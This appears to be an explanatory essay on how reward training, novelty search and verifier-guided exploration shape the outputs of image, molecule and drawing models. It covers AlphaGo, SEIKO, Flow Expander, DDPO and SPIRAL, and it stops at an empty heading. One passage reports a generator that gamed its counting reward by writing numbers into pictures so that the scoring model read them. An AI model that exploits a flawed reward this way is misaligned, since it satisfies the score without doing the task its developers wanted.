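Novelty search, a method from evolutionary computing, scores each output by how far it is from earlier ones, regardless of how well it performs the task. The score is usually the average distance to the nearest few outputs in a growing archive. Similar outputs score lower as more of them are found, which pushes the search toward different ones. In image generation, some researchers reward pictures that a classifier cannot place in any known style.

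The results depend on how the developer measures distance. Television static gets a high score if the measure compares pixels, because it is very far from any painting. If the measure compares subjects, a chartstitch portrait is close to every other portrait, so it gets almost no credit for its nautical contours and embroidered shadows.

Developers can also reward uncertainty by training several reward models on different samples of the scored outputs and giving a bonus where the models disagree. As developers score more outputs of the same kind, the disagreement usually shrinks, and so does the bonus. This method makes scoring more efficient, but the models can disagree about an output simply because it is bad in an unfamiliar way.

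### Three steps of one per cent

Suppose a style of reasoning has three steps: state a wrong answer, argue against it, and use the flaw to find the right answer. The base model takes the first step in 1% of its outputs, the second in 1% of those, and the third in 1% of the outputs that contain the first two. The whole style appears in one output in a million. If only the whole style earns a reward, it takes a million samples on average to get the first rewarded output.

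Now suppose training rewards each step separately. The first step appears after about 100 samples, and training makes it common. Once nearly every output starts with the first step, the second appears in about one output in 100, up from one in 10,000. After training makes the second step common too, finding the third takes about another 100 samples. Finding all three steps this way takes about 300 samples, instead of the million needed when only the full sequence is rewarded.

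Real training takes longer, because one success does not make the model repeat a step in every output. If only half of the outputs that reach a step complete it after training, the three searches take about 100, 200 and 400 samples. The total of about 700 is still more than a thousand times smaller than a million.

Rewarding only the finished result removes this advantage, because an output that completes two steps scores 0, the same as one that completes none. About 99.998% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no complete example, and the model learns nothing from them. The model takes the first step about 10,000 times in a million samples, but those attempts do not make it more likely to take that step again. Repeating the rounds does not help either, since each new policy starts with the same chances as the last.

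Staged rewards require somebody to know the stages in advance. A developer who rewards a wrong-answer opening and then a refutation has already invented the style, and training only teaches the model to use it. For the model to find a style that nobody had in mind, each intermediate step has to be rewarded for some other reason. For example, arguing against a wrong answer might make final answers slightly more accurate even when the model doesn't take the third step.

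### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. According to Google's announcement *AlphaGo*, the program's networks first learned to imitate human experts, training on 30 million of their moves until they could predict the human move 57% of the time. AlphaGo then improved by reinforcement learning, playing thousands of games against versions of itself.

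During a game, AlphaGo's policy network proposed promising moves, a search followed possible replies and counter-replies, and a value network estimated who was likely to win from the resulting positions. According to Okun, the version that played Lee could look 50 moves ahead.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, an estimate from a network trained on human games. Self-play and search led the program to choose the move anyway.

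A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is easy to sample, since ten thousand draws from the imitation network would have about a 63% chance of including it. Recognising that move 37 was good was the difficult part, and the search and the value network mattered for that. Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game, had the same 1-in-10,000 estimate, so a human could still find a move this unlikely. Move 37 on its own was therefore a selection from the tail of human play, though a plan that needed two such moves in a row would have had a chance of only about 1 in 100 million.

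The better evidence for new ways of playing comes from many games, because a single move is not a style. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a later account, credits the program with inspiring players around the world to discover new approaches. AlphaGo Master trained on games that its predecessors had played against themselves, so each generation's play became the next generation's data. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, so its play could not have come from human examples. After three days of self-play, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

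Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that randomness entered AlphaGo's training in several places, so a second training run might have produced a system that chose a different move.

Go rewards only the final result, the same arrangement that fails in the three-step example. It worked for AlphaGo because the program played against versions of itself. One side wins every game, so there is always a success to compare with a failure, and the opponent gets stronger as the program improves. The value network also learns from final results to estimate the outcome from any position, which gives the program something like a staged reward without anyone designing the stages.

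Both advantages depend on having an exact score and unlimited play. The rules determine who has won any finished game, even if nobody has seen a position like it, and a computer can play millions of games without human judges. People judging pictures can provide neither, because they work slowly, disagree with one another and change their minds. A reward model is faster, but it learned from judgements of existing pictures, so its scores are least reliable for the unfamiliar ones that exploration is supposed to find.

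### SEIKO

Chemistry is an intermediate case. Nobody can list all the useful molecules, but a program can check whether a proposed molecule obeys basic chemical rules. Several groups have used molecules to test how far they can push a generative model from its starting point.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called SEIKO for cases where each score is expensive, such as a laboratory measurement. In each round, SEIKO draws molecules from the current model, obtains scores for them, and updates its estimate of the reward, $\hat r$, along with an uncertainty bonus, $\hat g$. It then fine-tunes the model without asking for more scores. If $p_0$ is the base model and $p_{i-1}$ the model from the previous round, round $i$ looks for the model $p$ that maximises

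$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\hat r(x)+\hat g(x)]-\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i-1}).$$

Uehara and colleagues treat anything outside the base model's support as invalid, and SEIKO uses its first KL penalty, not a separate validity checker, to keep the search inside that support. The optimum for each round contains a power of $p_0$ as a factor, so the support argument applies to every round. If an output's estimated score plus bonus stayed at $s$, training would multiply its odds against a zero-scoring output by at most $\exp(s/\alpha)$, however many rounds it ran. That limit is enormous when $\alpha$ is very small, so the method can make rare outputs common, but it was not designed to produce outputs outside the base model's range.

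The molecule test started with a diffusion model trained on about 250,000 molecules from the ZINC database. The reward was a trained network's estimate of how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. SEIKO was limited to 10,000 of these scores, collected in four rounds of 2,500. Its best version averaged 0.88, compared with 0.82 for a method that collected all its scores from the base model before fine-tuning, and 0.72 for a version of SEIKO without the uncertainty bonus or the previous-round penalty. Exploration helped SEIKO find higher-scoring molecules, but the final model's output was no more varied. On a measure of variety, the best version scored 0.83 and the method that collected its scores in advance scored 0.85.

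### Flow Expander

In *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*, De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) made variety the goal. Their method, Flow Expander, works on flow models, which resemble diffusion models and learn a smooth path from random noise to a finished output. It has two versions, which differ in how much they rely on the validity checker.

The global version maximises entropy on the condition that every output passes the checker. Its ideal result is a model that produces all valid designs equally often, however likely each was under the base model. That requires a "strong" checker, which accepts every valid design and no invalid ones. De Santi and colleagues call such checkers "arguably rare" in scientific discovery. A "weak" checker rejects only some invalid designs, so maximising entropy would fill the model's output with the ones it misses.

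The local version is for weak checkers. It maximises

$$H(p)-\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

on the same condition. Setting the derivative to zero, as for the ordinary KL penalty, gives an optimum in which each accepted output has a probability proportional to $p_0(x)^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. This is the effect that a temperature of $1+1/\alpha$ would have if it applied to whole outputs instead of single tokens. The checker supplies what ordinary temperature lacks, a way of removing some of the nonsense.

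Flow Expander approaches this optimum by alternating between an expansion step, which fine-tunes the model towards less likely outputs, and a projection step, which fine-tunes it back towards outputs that the checker accepts.

The main molecule experiments used the local version and a very simple checker, which rejected any molecule with two atoms less than 0.975 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) apart. De Santi and colleagues measured how varied the molecules' three-dimensional shapes were with the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different items in a sample. They measured validity with the same distance rule plus RDKit, a standard chemistry program. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, Flow Expander raised the Vendi score from 89 to 100. An earlier exploration method without a checker reached 103, but only 69% of its molecules were valid, compared with 81% for Flow Expander.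 On GEOM-Drugs, a dataset of larger, drug-like molecules, Flow Expander raised the Vendi score from 476 to 529 and validity from 72% to 82%.

The penalty settings help explain how far the models could move. On QM9, $\alpha$ was 9, equivalent to a temperature of only 1.11. At the optimum, a molecule that started a million times less likely than another would still be about 250,000 times less likely. On GEOM-Drugs, $\alpha$ was 1/9, and the same molecule would end up only four times less likely. The runs lasted five and three iterations, so they may have stopped well short of either optimum. The gains in variety, 12% and 11%, are modest for a method meant to go beyond the data.

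### Active Flow Expansion

Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, aimed to expand a model's "generable set" to cover as much of the valid design space as possible. This set contains the designs whose probability density under the model meets a minimum threshold, and is close to accessible support.

In each round, the method steers the current model $p_t$ towards designs whose validity is uncertain. It looks for a sampling distribution $q$ that maximises

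$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\sigma_t(x)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_t),$$

where $\sigma_t(x)$ is the uncertainty about whether the checker will accept $x$. It sends the resulting designs to the checker and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. The next round starts from the new model. In the GEOM-Drugs experiment $\beta$ was 1/7, so if two molecules differed by 0.5 in uncertainty, ideal steering would multiply the odds of the more uncertain one by about 33. The KL penalty here refers to the current model, not the base model, so these shifts can accumulate over many rounds. Lee and colleagues call the procedure continued pre-training, although it resembles reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and an exploration bonus.

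A two-dimensional test shows how much the steering helps. The valid region was made up of alternating squares on a three-by-three board, and the base model covered 1.16% of it. After 500 rounds, Active Flow Expansion covered 94.27%. A simpler method that sampled normally and trained on whatever passed the checker made the model more reliable only in the areas it already covered, and coverage ended at 1.1%.

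In the molecule experiments, RDKit checked that each molecule's atoms had permissible bonds and that the molecule formed a single connected piece. Lee and colleagues drew 500 valid molecules from each model and counted clusters of similar structures. On QM9, Active Flow Expansion produced 88.4 clusters on average, compared with 45.4 for training on accepted samples without steering. Validity was about 95% or higher for both. On GEOM-Drugs, the base model produced 35.9 clusters, training on accepted samples produced 89.3, and Active Flow Expansion produced 144.3. Of the molecules Active Flow Expansion generated on GEOM-Drugs, 56.6% were valid.

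The fourfold growth in the number of clusters on GEOM-Drugs is much stronger evidence of exploration than Flow Expander's results, though the two papers measured variety differently. It doesn't establish that the molecules were new, because the count compares a model's samples with one another and not with the training data. Some of the added clusters could be kinds of molecule that are in the dataset but that the base model rarely produced. Lee and colleagues leave the question of whether the method leads to real discoveries to future work.

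Their theory explains why the method can reach distant designs without anyone specifying the intermediate steps. A new design counts as reachable if it is close enough to one that is valid by a comfortable margin. Suppose a known molecule has a 0.9 chance of passing the checker, the threshold for validity is 0.5, the safety margin is 0.05, and the chance can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Then every design within 3.5 units is reachable, and the safer ones can serve as starting points for the next step. This resembles the staged case, except that the checker rewards each intermediate molecule simply for being valid. The guarantee doesn't cover valid designs separated from the known ones by a wide stretch of invalid designs.

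### Why molecules have checkers and styles do not

A checker can help a model move beyond its training data only if the checker also works outside those data. RDKit does, because the rules about bonds apply even to molecules that nobody has made. Carbon, for example, normally forms four bonds in new drugs as well as familiar ones. The check also takes little computation, so it can be run many times. The GEOM-Drugs run used 96,000 molecules, in 1,500 rounds of 64, and it would take people a lot of work to judge that many pictures. Passing the check shows only that a molecule obeys certain rules. The molecule may still be useless or impossible to manufacture.

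Pictures have no comparable rules, since any arrangement of pixels is a possible picture. The value of a new look depends on how people respond to it, and a checker built from their past responses would favour what they already accept. A program that matched the taste of the Paris Salon juries of the 1860s would have rejected much of early Impressionism. The problem is worst for transformation in Boden's sense, because a style that drops an old rule will fail any checker that enforces that rule.

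A weak checker for pictures is possible. A program could test whether a teapot is still recognisable, much as Abrahamsen and Yao required a network to reconstruct the original photograph from each painting. It could also test whether the same look carries over from a teapot to a street scene. These tests would exclude static and one-off oddities, and a method like Flow Expander could then search the enormous range of pictures that remained. Most of the styles it found might interest no one, and the checker could not identify the ones that did.

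Uehara and colleagues also tested SEIKO on pictures. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to score higher on an aesthetic predictor, the usual substitute for human judgement, which had been trained on more than 400,000 human ratings. SEIKO was allowed 15,360 scores from the predictor and reached an average of 8.17, compared with 7.22 for the method that collected its scores in advance. The uncertainty bonus directed the search towards pictures for which the reward estimate was uncertain, but the final score still came from a predictor trained on people's ratings of existing pictures.

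## Image generators trained on a reward

We can't tell from SEIKO's aesthetic scores what its pictures looked like or whether the training data contained anything similar. Other researchers have described the pictures as well as the scores, which makes it easier to work out where a look came from. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, counted 91 publications in this field from 2024 and the first seven months of 2025, compared with 13 from 2019 and 2020.

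### Denoising as a series of decisions

The policy-gradient formula needs the probability of each output. This probability is too hard to calculate for a diffusion model, because the model removes noise in many small steps and countless sequences of noisy intermediate images can lead to the same final image.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating each step as a separate decision. In their method, DDPO, the model receives the prompt $c$ and the noisy picture $x_t$, and draws a slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu_\theta$ and fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$. The probability of one step is easy to calculate:

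$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Only the finished picture $x_0$ earns a reward, and every step that led to it shares the credit:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right].$$

Each step lands slightly off the mean by chance. Training moves the means towards where the steps landed if the finished picture scores better than usual for its prompt, and away if it scores worse. DDPO therefore explores through the randomness already in the sampler. Black and colleagues used 50 steps per picture and no KL penalty. To avoid overtraining, they chose by eye the last version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate.

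### Why flow models need added noise

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, are flow models. A flow model predicts a velocity $v$, the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should change to become a clean one. Its usual sampler follows the velocity, so the starting noise determines the picture. DDPO can't learn from such a sampler, because no step varies randomly around its mean.

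Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced it with a random sampler:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\left[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v\big)\right]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished picture), $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ sets its strength. The term with $\sigma_t^2$ compensates for the noise, so with very small steps the sampler would produce the same distribution of pictures as it would without the noise. The added randomness therefore doesn't make unfamiliar pictures more likely. It produces different sampling paths to compare during training, and only the reward then changes which pictures the model tends to make.

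When the reward was for legible lettering, training was slow at $a=0.1$ and much faster at 0.7. Raising $a$ to 1.0 didn't help further, and still larger values ruined the pictures, so every score was zero and training failed.

Only methods that reward individual steps need this conversion. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, DiffusionNFT, which compares finished pictures. It adds noise to them again and trains the velocity towards the high-scoring pictures and away from the low-scoring ones.

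Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement. After training with two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. A reward can therefore extend a skill somewhat beyond the cases used in training, but the skill here was counting objects rather than producing a style.

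### Four rewards and the looks they produced

Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried four rewards, mostly on pictures of animals. They did not search the training data for the resulting styles, so the table's last column is inferred from what large web collections usually contain.

| Reward | How they calculated it | Look after training | Did the look exist in the data? |
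|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | A predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings | Artistic drawings in place of natural-looking pictures | Yes |
| Compressibility | Smaller JPEG file at a fixed resolution | Smoothed animals without backgrounds | Almost certainly, for example in clip art |
| Incompressibility | Larger JPEG file | Sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually noise alone | Grainy pictures did, but pure noise has no subject |
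| Agreement with the prompt | Similarity between the prompt and another model's description of the picture | Cartoons | Yes |

The aesthetic reward favoured art, as might be expected from a predictor trained on ratings in which most of the top images contained artwork. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after training on 20,000 scored pictures. Black and colleagues had used 45 common animals in training, but the gains carried over to 38 other animals and, to a lesser extent, to 50 objects such as toasters and chairs. Reward training can evidently make a look recur across subjects, including some that were not used in training.

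Some looks are present in the pre-training data but unnamed, such as the look of highly compressible images. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user can't reliably prompt for a picture that makes a small JPEG. Training on the reward favored such pictures even without a word for them. A person could still have described the result ("a plain background, smooth shading"), and the base model could probably have followed that prompt.

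The strangest result came from a flaw in the reward. When prompts specified a number of animals, the model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA, the model that described the pictures, took the count from the lettering. The pre-training data may well have contained no misspelled labels giving the wrong number of animals, but it did contain pictures with labels, and image generators of that period often garbled their lettering.

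### Why the animals became cartoons

For the fourth reward, Black and colleagues used prompts in which the 45 animals rode a bike, played chess or washed dishes. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was the description's similarity to the prompt, as measured by BERTScore. After training, the pictures matched their prompts much better. Nearly all of them also became more like cartoons or paintings, although the reward had no term for style.

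Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is the pre-training data, where a bear washing dishes is more likely to be an illustration than a photograph. Suppose the base model responds to that prompt with photographic pictures 80% of the time and cartoons 20%. It gets the activity right in 2% of the photographic pictures and 40% of the cartoons, because its training data contained far more cartoon bears doing housework. Then 83% of the correct pictures are cartoons. A reward for correctness alone would turn a mostly photographic model into a mostly cartoon one, even if LLaVA scored correct pictures in both styles equally.

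LLaVA may also recognise simple drawings more easily and therefore give them higher scores. Comparing its scores for a cartoon and a photograph of the same scene would test this, as would replacing it with human judges. Black and colleagues report neither test, and both causes may have contributed. In either case, the image generator learned the cartoon look in pre-training, and training on the reward made it the default.

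The same experiment has a better candidate for something new. The base model never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues think that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed, and that the model improved on it only because it was also learning from other animals and activities. Training on those prompts changed shared weights, which changed outputs the model had not successfully sampled. However, the model learned to draw a new scene in an existing style.

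### Rewarding pictures that fit no known style

In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried to reward departures from known styles directly. Their Creative Adversarial Network is a variation on the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They trained the second network, the discriminator, on 75,753 paintings labelled by style, with 25 styles from Early Renaissance to Pop Art. It predicted whether each generated picture was art and which of the 25 styles it belonged to.

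The generator's training favoured pictures that the discriminator accepted as art but could not assign to a style. If $p_k$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to style $k$, and $K$ is the number of styles, the ambiguity loss is

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\log p_k+\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\log(1-p_k)\right].$$

The loss is smallest when the discriminator assigns every style the same probability. With 25 styles, that means 4% each and a loss of about 4.2. If the discriminator assigns 99% to one style and divides the rest equally among the others, the loss is about 11.9. As in Abrahamsen and Yao's experiment, the generator learned directly from the error signal, without reinforcement learning.

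Most of the pictures looked abstract, with no recognisable figures. Elgammal and colleagues tested whether the network had simply failed to imitate art by training a version that learned the 25 styles without the ambiguity loss. This version produced rough portraits, landscapes and religious scenes, so the loss had changed what the generator made.

In their first study, 18 participants guessed whether each picture was by an artist or a computer. They attributed 53% of the network's pictures to an artist, compared with 41% of paintings shown at the Art Basel fair in 2016 and 85% of a set of Abstract Expressionist paintings. This test measures how well the pictures pass for human work, so a perfect copyist would score higher. In a second study, participants rated novelty from 1 to 5, giving the network's pictures an average of 3.27, the Abstract Expressionist paintings 3.03 and the Art Basel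 paintings 2.69. Elgammal and colleagues acknowledge that these viewers may have been judging by older tastes.

The most useful comparison isolates the effect of the ambiguity loss. Art history students saw pairs of pictures, one from a version of the network trained with the loss and one from a version trained without it. They chose the picture from the version with the loss as more novel 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the effect is modest. The students compared the pictures with each other, not with the paintings in the training data.

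In *Style Ambiguity Loss Using CLIP*, Baker (2024) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 2 using DDPO. The reward combined style ambiguity with a score for matching the prompt, which was "painting", "drawing" or "art". (The printed formula adds a quantity that is smallest for ambiguous pictures, so it needs a minus sign to reward them.) Baker trained six models, using three ways of classifying style and two sets of paintings. One classifier came from a Creative Adversarial Network. The other two used CLIP, which places pictures and text in a common space, to compare each picture with the names of styles or with clusters of similar paintings.

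Three of the six models produced blurry abstract patterns that did not match their prompts. Participants rated novelty on the same five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. The best model averaged 3.33, and only one other averaged above 3. Baker did not ask participants to rate pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 2, so the ratings can't show that training made its output more novel.

An earlier version of this work, *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss* (2024), did compare the trained models with the original, measuring how similar the visual features of their pictures were for the same prompt and starting noise. The average similarity was between 0.26 and 0.30 when the original model used its full 30 steps, and no higher when it used fewer steps and made rougher pictures. The paper concludes that the trained models had learned a new "style"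 and not just blurriness. The comparison doesn't support that, because a model that had switched entirely to an existing style such as Rococo could also have scored low, and the comparison didn't measure whether a trained model's own pictures shared a style.

### Why hard to classify is not the same as new

A picture can confuse a style classifier in several ways. It might combine known styles, such as Baroque and Cubism, be too blurred to show any style, or belong to an old style that the classifier was not trained on. Elgammal and colleagues' 25 labels did not include ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock tradition, so a faithful imitation of Hokusai could have earned a good ambiguity score.

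The reward can also penalize a style that is new. A classifier with a fixed list has to divide its probability among the listed styles, and it may assign nearly all of it to one style even when a picture is unlike any in its training data. A classifier trained on every style up to 1880 might have confidently labelled Seurat's first Pointillist paintings as Impressionist, and the ambiguity loss would then have penalized the generator for producing similar ones.

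Unclassifiable pictures don't necessarily share a style, because each can be ambiguous in a different way. The ambiguity loss is calculated for one picture at a time, so it can't reward the generator for repeating a look across pictures.

### Mode collapse and house styles

Mode collapse makes an image model repeat a style, whether its users want it or not. Rewarding ambiguity doesn't have this effect, and Karl Sims's program didn't sustain a style either. *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Branwen's website, attributes "the Midjourney look" to this kind of narrowing, and suggests that developers tolerate it because each picture seems good until someone looks at many together.

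A small preference among raters can make a style almost disappear from a model's output. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two pictures' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer the first. If 55% of people prefer a glossy picture to a matt one, the difference is about 0.2. Suppose the base model makes equal numbers of each and developers set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.05. At the optimum, the odds of a glossy picture rise by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55, so 98% of the pictures are glossy even though 45% of people prefer matt.

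In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) used the Vendi score to measure the loss of variety in a model that generates celebrity faces. DDPO training with the aesthetic reward cut the effective number of different faces from 10.34 to 4.55, while the average aesthetic score rose only from 5.11 to 5.55. The new faces clustered around the base model's highest-scoring sample, which suggests that training made a look the model could already produce more common.

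*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) calls this loss of diversity an inherent "curse" of reward training, but Barceló and colleagues' other results make it look less inevitable. When they rewarded small files, the Vendi score rose to 13.04, and the faces became darker but more varied. They did not count this as a success because they wanted to keep the original model's range, and extra variety may come from outside it. Variety from outside that range would be more interesting to someone looking for new styles.

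A house style can still be an unusual combination of ordinary features, because training can favour each feature separately, as in the chartstitch example. Suppose gloss, strong backlighting, saturated colour, a centred subject and dense detail each appear in 10% of a model's pictures, and preference training raises each to 90%. If the five features remain independent, the share of pictures with all five rises from one in 100,000 to 59%, even if the training data contain very few examples of the combination. This seems the most likely way for ordinary preference training to produce a look that the base model hardly ever made.

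Current models also tend to lose variety. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, a reward model based on people's choices between pictures. Without a KL penalty, the outputs converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost identical pictures. Ordinary quality scores did not reveal this loss of variety, and the aesthetic score was higher without the penalty (6.15) than with it (5.92).

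Preference training can also make a model worse at styles that users request. *Style-GRPO*, which presents a method for redrawing a picture in a requested style, tests two general preference rewards. Training on them lowered the model's style score from 3.82 to 3.65 and 3.56 respectively, whereas training on the style score itself raised it to 3.91. That gain is partly circular, since the same score served as reward and test. The two declines are more informative and suggest that general preferences pull pictures away from the requested style.

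Most measures of collapse don't isolate style. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, where pictures lose recognisable content, from diversity collapse, where they become alike. It measures diversity collapse by the average distance between pairs of pictures. A model that gives the same glossy finish to many different poses and backgrounds could still score fairly well on such a measure.

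### The case of "Shrimp Jesus"

The "Shrimp Jesus" pictures that spread on Facebook in 2024 show Jesus merged with shrimp, and are often shiny and brightly lit. Branwen asks when this look became a style, and it is also unclear what produced it.

The subject combines two familiar things, and whoever wrote the prompts may have asked for it. The rendering style could come from preference training, or the model could have already learned it from digital art on the web. The people who posted the pictures also had a reason to repeat whatever attracted likes, which could produce a recurring look even if the generator's weights never changed. Giving the same prompts to one generator before and after its reward training would help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

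### Training for variety

The simplest remedy is a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues found that a penalised model took longer to train but kept its variety, and it achieved about 94% of the PickScore gain of a model that converged on a single look. Their result conflicts with evidence, cited by Black and colleagues, that the penalty might do no more than stopping training early.

Barceló and colleagues instead changed which denoising steps they trained. Early steps largely settle a picture's overall structure, and later ones its details. Training mainly from intermediate steps onward kept the Vendi score at 9.89, close to the original 10.34. But the aesthetic score rose only to 5.18, so the model stayed varied partly because it had learned little. A version that chose the starting step automatically did better, with an aesthetic score of 5.41 and a Vendi score of 9.59.

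Other researchers reward variety itself. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* adds incentives for diversity to the training. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) scored whole batches of pictures. A classifier sorted the people in each batch by skin tone, and the reward was higher when the shares were closer to equal. The same method could encourage a mixture of styles, but only styles that the classifier already distinguishes. A batch with equal numbers of pictures in each of Elgammal and colleagues' 25 styles would receive the maximum reward even though none of the styles was new.

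## Language models that paint by writing programs

The styles that image generators produce after reward training may come from finished pictures in their pre-training data. Some researchers have instead trained a model to issue commands that a separate program turns into a picture, with a reward that depends on the picture. The style then depends partly on what the painting program can do, and in some cases the model has never seen a drawing.

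### SPIRAL

Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, trained a network called SPIRAL to use an open-source paint program. For each stroke, the network chose the end point, curve, pressure, width and colour. It could also move the brush without painting. The reward came from a discriminator, as in Elgammal and colleagues' network. The error signal could pass back through Abrahamsen and Yao's simulated brush but not through the paint program, so Ganin and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

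SPIRAL had 20 strokes for each picture. Its copies of celebrity photographs were blurry but had the right background colour, hair colour and face position. Later strokes completely covered many of the early ones. SPIRAL was rewarded only for the finished picture, so it was hard to tell during training which strokes had helped. DeepMind (2018) was aiming for systems that could understand the brush strokes in a painting as well as the pixels, not for a new style.

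A year later, Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, gave each stroke its own reward:

$$r_t=D(c_t)-D(c_{t-1}),$$

where $c_t$ is the canvas after step $t$ and $D$ is the discriminator's score. Added up over a whole picture, these rewards equal the final score minus the score of the blank canvas, so the total still favours the same pictures. But a useful stroke now gets credit immediately. Without this change, the network did little of use until the last 15 to 60 steps, however many it had. With it, the network could use up to 1,000.

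The most interesting drawings took only 17 steps. Some networks drew a large circle for the face, a dot for each eye, and single lines for the nose and mouth. Some also used bright colours and thin strokes, though nothing in the reward specifically encouraged either. Mellor and colleagues had trained the networks on photographs of faces and no drawings, so this way of drawing was entirely absent from the data. They point out that children and novice illustrators make similar drawings, so the style was not historically new.

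### How the stroke limit shaped the drawings

A short drawing can hold little detail. In the original SPIRAL, the two points that define a stroke each lie on a 32-by-32 grid, pressure has 10 levels, and each of the three colour components has 20. A stroke carries about 37 bits of information, not counting brush width, so 20 strokes carry about 750. An uncompressed colour picture of the same size, 64 by 64 pixels, takes 98,304 bits. The network has to omit nearly everything, and the discriminator gives it a higher score for keeping whatever makes the result most like a face.

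The reward favoured realism regardless of the number of steps. When Mellor and colleagues allowed 400 or 1,000 steps, the portraits became much more realistic. The simple faces were therefore the network's best attempt at a photograph with very few strokes. The discriminators could always tell the drawings from photographs, but they still scored some drawings higher than others, which was enough for the networks to learn.

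Nakano, who built a similar painting program in January 2019, had argued that style can emerge from the limits of a medium, citing a set of museum portraits made from shards of glass, whose look no brush could reproduce. A medium's errors can also contribute to a style. Nakano's network painted inside a learned imitation of the paint program, where it learned to make lines thicker than the real program's largest brush could by using short, sharply curved strokes. The thick lines did not appear when Nakano ran the same commands in the real program.

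A very restrictive medium can also make the drawings repetitive. Mellor and colleagues trained some networks to match greyscale photographs using only an opaque black pen. The networks often drew recognisable faces, but each network produced only minor variations on a single picture, an extreme case of mode collapse.

The style depends partly on the course each network's training happens to take, as well as on the medium. Mellor and colleagues usually trained ten networks together, and networks with the same brush and the same number of steps sometimes developed visibly different styles. For example, one made line drawings while another used realistic shading. These networks differed only in their weights and in two training settings that the procedure adjusted during training.

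The evidence consists mostly of selected pictures, and each network that drew faces was trained only on faces. Mellor and colleagues trained separate networks on other subjects, such as catamarans and daisies, with less reliable results. It is unclear whether one network could have applied its style to several subjects.

### Narreddi's watercolours

In August 2026 Surya Narreddi, a designer in Brooklyn, posted a video of watercolours by a language model. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the project, which produced close-ups of flowers. Narreddi and Cameron Franz started with Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Given a prompt such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour", Qwen wrote a JavaScript program that used p5.brush, a library that simulates pigment on paper. A web browser ran the program and saved the picture.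 Other models then scored the picture, and Narreddi and Franz used the scores to update Qwen with GRPO.

The first reward combined nine signals, and the average reward stopped rising at about 0.65. Every painting was a flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. Narreddi found that five of the signals, including separate scores for aesthetics and technique, correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they mostly measured the same thing. Another signal, for program length, made up about a third of the reward but gave the model nothing more to learn after step 30.

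Narreddi replaced the absolute scores with comparisons. The judge model saw the new painting beside two reference paintings and picked the better hibiscus watercolour. To build the reference pool, Narreddi rated 1,664 generated pictures one at a time, keeping 581 and placing 117 in the top tier, "love". The flowers improved, and the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. Narreddi also reports that the new run passed the old plateau three times faster, but this is weaker evidence because a score of 0.65 on one reward does not mean the same as 0.65 on another.

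### The open reproduction

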